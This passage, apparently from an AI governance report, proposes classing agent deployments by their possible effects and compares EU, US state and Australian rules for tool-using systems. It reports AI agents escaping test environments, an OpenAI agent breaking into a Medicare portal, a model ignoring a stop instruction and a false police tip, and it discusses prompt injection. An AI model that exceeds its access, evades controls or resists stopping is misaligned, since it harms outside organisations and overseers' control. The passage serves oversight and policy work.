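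Supporters of access rules concede part of this. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. If it were capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet.

But some limits don't weaken as models improve. A more capable model still can't make `issue_refund` pay more than 500 euros a day, though it may be better at getting around the limit by finding a software fault or talking an employee into raising it. So enforcement has to become stronger as models improve, but access doesn't have to become narrower. OpenAI's July and September incidents were failures of enforcement in this sense.

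Hilton also considered that there might be a period when models could do serious damage but couldn't escape a closed environment. He wasn't persuaded that this justified more caution. The 2026 evidence is mixed. Some of OpenAI's models escaped, but a cached web would have stopped the small model from sending the false police tip.

OpenAI now says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, which suggests that Hilton overestimated how much restricting access would hinder at least that work. OpenAI's stricter standards have still caused delays. A defender of Hilton could add that a weaker model with more access may do the same work more safely than a stronger one that is tightly confined. That is a good reason to choose the model and its access together, but access still matters.

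The objection still holds for the most capable models. We can't show that such a model is safe just by narrowing its access, so some duties have to apply to the model wherever it runs. Hilton himself saw a bright line at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, and wanted people to think carefully before crossing it.

### Public weights and misleading labels

Anyone can download a model whose weights are public and attach whatever tools they like. Shevlane explains that people with their own copy can remove its safeguards, and that the developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back.

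An access rule can still apply to an organisation that deploys such a model. The shop's refund limits work the same way whoever trained the model. But the rule does little to stop a private person from running the model at home to commit fraud. Banks and websites can limit what that person's agent does to them, as they do with human fraudsters. The objection therefore holds against any plan that relies on access rules alone. Before releasing weights, a developer would have to assess the model as if it had every tool. Sharkey and colleagues would forbid the release unless someone could demonstrate that it was safe.

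Developers can also present an open tool as a constrained one. If a rule applied to "browsers" and exempted "tools", a company could avoid it by calling its browser a tool. A rule about effects is harder to evade because an assessor can test it. If a company claims that its tool never contacts outside systems, the assessor can ask the tool to contact the assessor's own server, and a single request arriving there disproves the claim. If nothing arrives, the claim may still be false, especially if the company keeps the code secret.

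### Four classes of effect

The classification below builds on these arguments but doesn't come from any of the published proposals. It sorts deployments by the effects they can have, regardless of what the developer calls their tools.

| Class | Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads stored data | No request leaves the organisation and nothing outside the conversation changes | The user gets false information or sees a record they shouldn't |
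| Reads live data | The system contacts outside sites only to retrieve content | An address carries private data out, or opening a link changes something |
| Changes things within a set bound | Code outside the model enforces a limit that somebody can state in advance | The loss reaches that limit |
| Acts anywhere | Nobody can state such a limit | Anything the accounts and the network allow |

An assessor should classify the whole deployment, because tools that look harmless separately can leak data when combined. Only limits enforced outside the model should count, since a model may fail to follow an instruction to stop, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If a developer can't demonstrate a limit, the assessor should treat the system as one that can act anywhere.

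The class doesn't measure how much harm a tool could do. A tool that can only open or close one valve in a chemical plant has a fixed set of actions, but one of them might cause an explosion. Reading live data can also do more damage than issuing a 40-euro refund. Assessors would still need to consider the deployment context, as Stix and colleagues propose.

The refund assistant counts as changing things within a set bound as long as customers can see only their own orders. When the shop also let it read any order and send free-text replies, the limit on money remained, but the assistant could reveal any customer's address to whoever wrote in. That version counts as acting anywhere until the shop restores the ownership check or limits the replies.

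A research assistant that browses a cached copy of the web reads only stored data if its isolation works. Text planted in a stored page could then distort its report but couldn't make it buy anything. OpenAI's September model also used a cached web, but it could still reach outside systems. Somebody should therefore test a deployment's isolation before it is classed as limited to stored data.

A consumer browser agent logged in to a person's accounts can act on any website. Its developer can restrict some of what it does. For example, a payment card with a 50-euro limit caps the agent's spending, but the agent could still send an embarrassing message from the user's email account.

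An agent that runs code inside an AI laboratory is the hardest to classify. It may do little more than read stored data if it has no network and only temporary files, but it acts anywhere if it has access keys to the company's code and computers, even though no customer uses it. Stix and colleagues regard AI research and development as high-stakes, which is a reason to doubt the agent's isolation until someone has tested it by attacking it.

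### Duties in proportion

Two published proposals scale duties to risk. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) bases controls on the actions a system can take, with lighter controls for low-risk systems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) would automate low-risk actions, require a person's confirmation for medium-risk ones and require independent verification for high-risk ones. The next table assigns duties to the four classes. Those assignments are a judgement that goes beyond both proposals.

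| Duty | Reads stored data | Reads live data | Changes things within a set bound | Acts anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with the real tools | Check the isolation | Check which addresses it can request | Try to exceed the limit | Attack it, and repeat for each new model |
| Assess again | When a data source or connection changes | When the permitted sites change | When a tool or limit changes | When a tool or model changes, and at set intervals |
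| Keep logs | Queries and results | Also every address requested | Every call, result and refusal | Everything, where the agent can't alter it |
| Ask a person first | No | Only for sensitive data | Above a set amount | Before every irreversible act |
| Stop the system | Switch it off by hand | Cut the network by hand | Suspend the tool by hand | Automatically, with regular tests |

Testing a model without its tools does not test the system that will be deployed. But testing an agent that can act on any website can do harm if the sites are live, as the UK AI Security Institute found. The tester should connect the real tools to copies of the sites and check that the agent cannot reach the originals. For the refund assistant, a program can try every possible tool call in an afternoon.

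Requiring a new assessment for every small change would be too burdensome. LawAI's idea of permitted modifications, which are changes approved in advance, could help. The shop's approval might allow it to lower the refund limit or reword a tool's description without review, but not to add a tool. If a browser agent accepts tools from the sites it visits, its operator can't list the changes in advance, so the agent also needs assessments at set intervals.

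Approval requests work only if people read them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they offered little besides constant permission requests and AI guardrails, which users cannot always control. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that an agent might subtly nudge users towards approving. To reduce that risk, the software could build each request from details in the tool call, such as the recipient and the amount, instead of the model's explanation.

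Reserving approval for actions that nobody can undo also helps. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible when they're made in a system that keeps earlier versions, but not commands to an industrial chemical process. Sending an email is also irreversible, though drafting one isn't.

A bound on possible harm also determines how quickly a system must be stopped. If the shop takes a full day to switch off its assistant, it loses at most 1,000 euros, because the daily count restarts only once in that time. There is no such maximum for an agent that can act anywhere. When OpenAI had to end its September run by hand, nobody could have said beforehand how much harm the delay might cause.

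These classes will be less useful if most systems can eventually act anywhere. *How are AI agents used?* finds that usage is concentrating on general-purpose tools, which are harder to govern than a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, for example. Stix and colleagues also expect economic pressure to erode restrictions over time. Lighter duties for bounded systems would give developers some reason to resist that pressure, but they may accept the heavier duties if a browser earns enough money.

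### Who is responsible

A typical deployment involves a model developer, one or more tool providers and the organisation that deploys the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what agent-building software provides with what the deploying organisation must add. LangGraph, for example, can pause a run before or after a step and replay it later. The organisation still has to decide who may authorise what, record where data came from and set budgets. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK includes tool permissions, but the organisation must ensure that an agent passes on only some of its rights when it delegates work to another.

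Many organisations may not be doing this. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, 8 of 35 participants described limiting which tools their agents could use or how they could use them, and 9 described controlling access to data and tools. The others may have done so without mentioning it.

None of these works settles how to divide responsibility among the three parties. One sensible principle, offered here as analysis, is that each should answer for what it controls and can check:

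- The model developer tests how well the model resists planted instructions and how it behaves at a restriction, publishes results for each kind of access, and announces changes to the model.
- The tool provider describes everything the tool's code does, including what it sends elsewhere, and announces changes before making them.
- The deploying organisation chooses the combination, sets the limits and the accounts' permissions, keeps the logs and operates the stop.

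Under this division, the publisher of postmark-mcp is responsible for the line that copied users' emails, and a company that installed the update without review shares the blame. If the refund assistant emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop, which removed the ownership check, is mainly responsible. Every tool worked as its provider described, and only the shop could see all of them together. The model's developer would share responsibility if it had claimed that the model reliably ignores such emails.

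When one organisation supplies the environment and another supplies the model, as in the tests Irregular built, someone also has to verify the connection between them. A contract could state the intended access and say who must test it before each run.

Model developers could do more to police their customers' tools, since they see the tools' definitions. That would give a few companies power over what everyone else may build. Shevlane discusses the same worry about structured access and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the standards that developers apply.

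The division works worst where one company fills all three roles. The developer of a consumer browser agent often supplies the model, the browser and the service, and the user can check very little. When an AI laboratory uses a system internally, there is no outside customer to complain. The case for an outside assessor is therefore strongest for consumer agents and internal laboratory systems that can act anywhere. The assessor would need to see the real tools, the network settings and the logs.

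## What laws and standards ask of tool-using systems

Most recent AI laws single out models by the amount of computing used to train them. California, New York and Illinois set the line at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models normally begin at 10²⁵. Giving a model a new tool or an internet connection doesn't change that number. But a system's risk depends on its access as well as its model, so five questions are useful for comparing the rules:

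- Does the text mention tools or network access?
- Does a change of tools lead to a new assessment?
- Must anyone keep logs of what the system did?
- Does it cover use inside the developer's own company?
- Must anyone report incidents?

The table covers the main laws and the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Instrument | Status | Tools or network | Reassess when tools change | Logs | Internal use | Incident reports |
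|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | One factor in classifying a model | Not expressly | Records of serious incidents | Partly | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, as "affordances" | If the developer chooses that trigger | Records kept before incidents happen | Yes, including development | Within 2 to 15 days |
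| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in a rule on suppliers | If the change is "substantial" | Automatic logs of events | Yes, except research | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | No | No | No | Catastrophic risks | Within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Within 72 hours |
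| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No | No | No | Catastrophic risks | Within 72 hours |

The New York entries are based on a law firm's comparison. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

### The EU's rules for models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the few models powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure the models against attack. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's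 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

An annex to the Act lists a model's tools among the criteria for deciding whether it has systemic risk. If it does, Article 55 requires the provider to judge whether a new tool matters to that risk, as with any other possible source.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. Developers who sign it promise to run light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, user access or affordances, among other things. Apollo Research used "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities a system has. A developer could therefore promise to test a model again whenever it gets a browser or a command line.

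But the developer doesn't have to choose that trigger. The list ends in "and/or", so a developer that tests its models every few months, whatever their tools, can still satisfy the wording. According to the code's preface, the safety chapter concerns models and not systems, though signatories should consider other software they can foresee someone building the model into.

The code also calls for signatories to document relevant information in advance, because information that could explain an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer learns that anything happened. It does not specify whether this includes every tool call and result.

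Providers' reporting duties depend on how much harm occurred. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. In draft guidance for high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) says the Act doesn't define an ordinary "incident" or require anyone to report one.

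An AI error can be reportable even if it leads to harm only indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that hurts a patient only after a doctor acts on it. By the same reasoning, a false statement that an agent enters in a form could be reportable if somebody acts on it and serious harm follows, but not if a spam filter catches it first.

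### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules come closest to regulating a whole system, including its tools. The system must log events automatically, and the organisation using it must keep the logs for at least six months. Someone must be able to intervene or stop the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the first assessment. A provider could therefore list likely new tools there and add them later without repeating the assessment.

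None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the high-risk category will depend on a system's purpose rather than what it can access. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk even without a network connection. A general browser agent logged in to someone's email may fall outside the category, and the shop's refund assistant almost certainly would.

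### Three states, one template

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Its starting date is 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

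These laws set a high threshold for harm. In Illinois, for example, the version of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

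A critical safety incident must meet one of four criteria. The first three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Within those limits, the law covers internal use. A large developer must manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company, and normally sends the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use.

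The law doesn't mention tools. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer's own framework explains what counts as substantial. Connecting the same model to a browser doesn't obviously modify the model. The law also requires companies to keep certain documents for years, but these don't include logs of what an agent did.

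### Voluntary commitments and technical advice

The most direct advice on tools is voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment. It also advises organisations to choose the points where a person must approve an action, and to keep testing and monitoring the agent after deployment. It applies both to agents that organisations build for themselves and to those they buy.

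The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. It recommends using ordinary code to limit what a system can do once the model has read outside text. If the remaining risk is too high for a particular use, a language model may not be suitable.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for agents in the same month. The risks include misuse of tools, excessive privileges, compromised suppliers and agents that go beyond their assigned role. Developers can use the list as a checklist, but it does not define a minimum standard that a system must meet.

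In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on securing agents, and a month later its parent agency, NIST, announced an initiative on agent standards. In guidance dated 13 July, the Australian Signals Directorate discusses the software around the model, which it calls the harness. Digital Policy Alert lists this guidance in *Cyber Security Centre's inquiry into frontier models and impact on cyber security*. None of this work creates a legal duty by itself, though a customer can write any of it into a contract.

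President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which contains company commitments rather than technical advice. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a government agency couldn't use it to demand a report if an agent broke into its website.

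### The Medicare portal

Australia learned in September 2026 that no one had been required to warn it about a break-in by an AI agent. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

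OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles said the agent's activity on three other Australian government sites appeared entirely normal.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI's internal record of it. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

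OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account and on news reports. The company concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

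The next table shows how each reporting rule would apply to this case. It assumes that OpenAI knew enough to report on 12 August, and ignores for now whether each rule was already in force.

| Rule | Latest date for a first report | Would the breach have counted? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | Doubtful, since the harm was small and outside the EU |
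| California SB 53 | 27 August | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 15 August | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 August | No |
| Australia's planned rule | Undecided | Probably |

The state laws set short enough reporting deadlines, but their definitions exclude this case. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The deception test doesn't apply either, because it concerns controls set by the developer, and this agent got past blocks on someone else's website. New York and Illinois also had no reporting duty in force in August 2026.

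Even a report under these laws might not have helped Canberra. Developers report to state officials in California or Illinois, or to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the organisation whose system the model entered. The Illinois text lets officials forward reports within the state and to the federal government, but doesn't mention victims or foreign governments. Of the rules in the table, only the planned Australian one would clearly have brought Canberra an earlier warning.

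The Illinois text offers one way to address OpenAI's stated reason for waiting. A developer's first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and the developer may amend it later. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have sent a short first report by 15 August, 26 days before its email, and continued to investigate.

None of the reporting deadlines in the table would have shortened the first 55 days, because they all start when the developer becomes aware. Shortening that period would take logs that somebody checks soon after each run, which the state laws don't require.

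### Australia's response

A rapid government review of the case produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. The review has not been published. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is to consider mandatory reporting within a set time, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This definition depends on what the model did, not how many people it harmed, so it would probably have covered the Medicare breach.

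Australia plans to require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The government has not yet settled the exact reporting period and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. It also plans to create a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

Another recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. The Medicare breach broke no existing Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

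The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues for criminal liability, saying AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Illinois' maximum fine for a first violation is a million dollars, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The difficulty with an offence based on "reasonable steps" is defining them. For an agent in training, they could include testing that its network is closed before each run and that the automatic stop works.

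### Internal testing

The three states' laws apply inside the developer's laboratory, but only to catastrophic risks. The EU Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but it's unclear whether that includes a test in which an agent gets out of an environment that was meant to be closed. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have triggered any of the reporting duties in the first table.

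The case for a wider duty is that people outside the company can't protect themselves from tests they don't know about. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach of its portal, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked hadn't noticed either.

One objection is that a developer reviewing billions of runs could overwhelm a regulator with reports of failed logins and misread error pages. A narrower test, such as requiring a report only when a model enters or changes somebody else's system without permission, would reduce the number. Under that test, Anthropic's search of its transcripts would have led to four reports, and perhaps a few more for the milder cases it found later.

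A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light partly because both companies searched old records, and a company that expects each discovery to bring a fine has a reason to search less. The EU code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Australia's fourth recommendation goes further, suggesting legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks.

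Such protection should depend on reporting promptly, or it would reward a company that waits until it expects a journalist to find out. It also shouldn't replace a duty to warn the affected organisation, which needs the information sooner than any regulator does. Both changes seem worth making, because a short notice takes the developer little effort.

### Outside tool servers

A company that offers tools to other people's models has almost no duties under these rules. The state laws regulate those who train very large models. The Illinois definition excludes harm by a model "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. If a tool's own code caused all the harm, as with the email package that copied every message to a stranger, the law doesn't cover it.

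The EU will partly close this gap when its rules for high-risk AI systems take effect. The supplier of a tool used in a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the system's provider covering the information and technical access the provider needs. However, most free and open-source tools are exempt, probably including a large share of public MCP servers. The rule also doesn't apply to tools in assistants that are not high-risk.

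A law could require suppliers to disclose what their tools send elsewhere and to announce changes in advance, because only the supplier always knows both.

However, many of these servers are probably short-lived experiments, and their developers might ignore such a law or stop sharing their work. Criminals would ignore it too. A company that uses a tool can already partly protect itself by pinning versions and limiting the data the tool receives.

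A reasonable compromise would apply the duty to businesses that sell tools and to the catalogues that list them, but not to volunteers. Catalogues could verify publishers and warn users when a tool changes. The deploying organisation would remain responsible for any volunteer's tool it chose to connect.

### Independent verification

Rules about access are of little use if nobody outside the company checks whether it follows them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations of the law.

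Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's law the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Senate's text requires annual audits starting in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

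These audits check whether a company complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes internal controls. An auditor could do a thorough audit without trying to send a request out of a training environment. In OpenAI's September incident, documents describing an offline environment would have looked satisfactory, while a direct test might have found the gap in its network restrictions.

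An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models or developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given them a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but a developer that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one.

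Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian government plans to have its AI Safety Institute evaluate models, and that companies could face penalties for refusing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set skill requirements for people who test models and investigate incidents. Evaluating the model alone would miss the problem in the Medicare case, where the agent could reach live websites and lacked the usual safeguards, so the institute would also need the right to test the tools, accounts and network connections that a developer gives its models before release.
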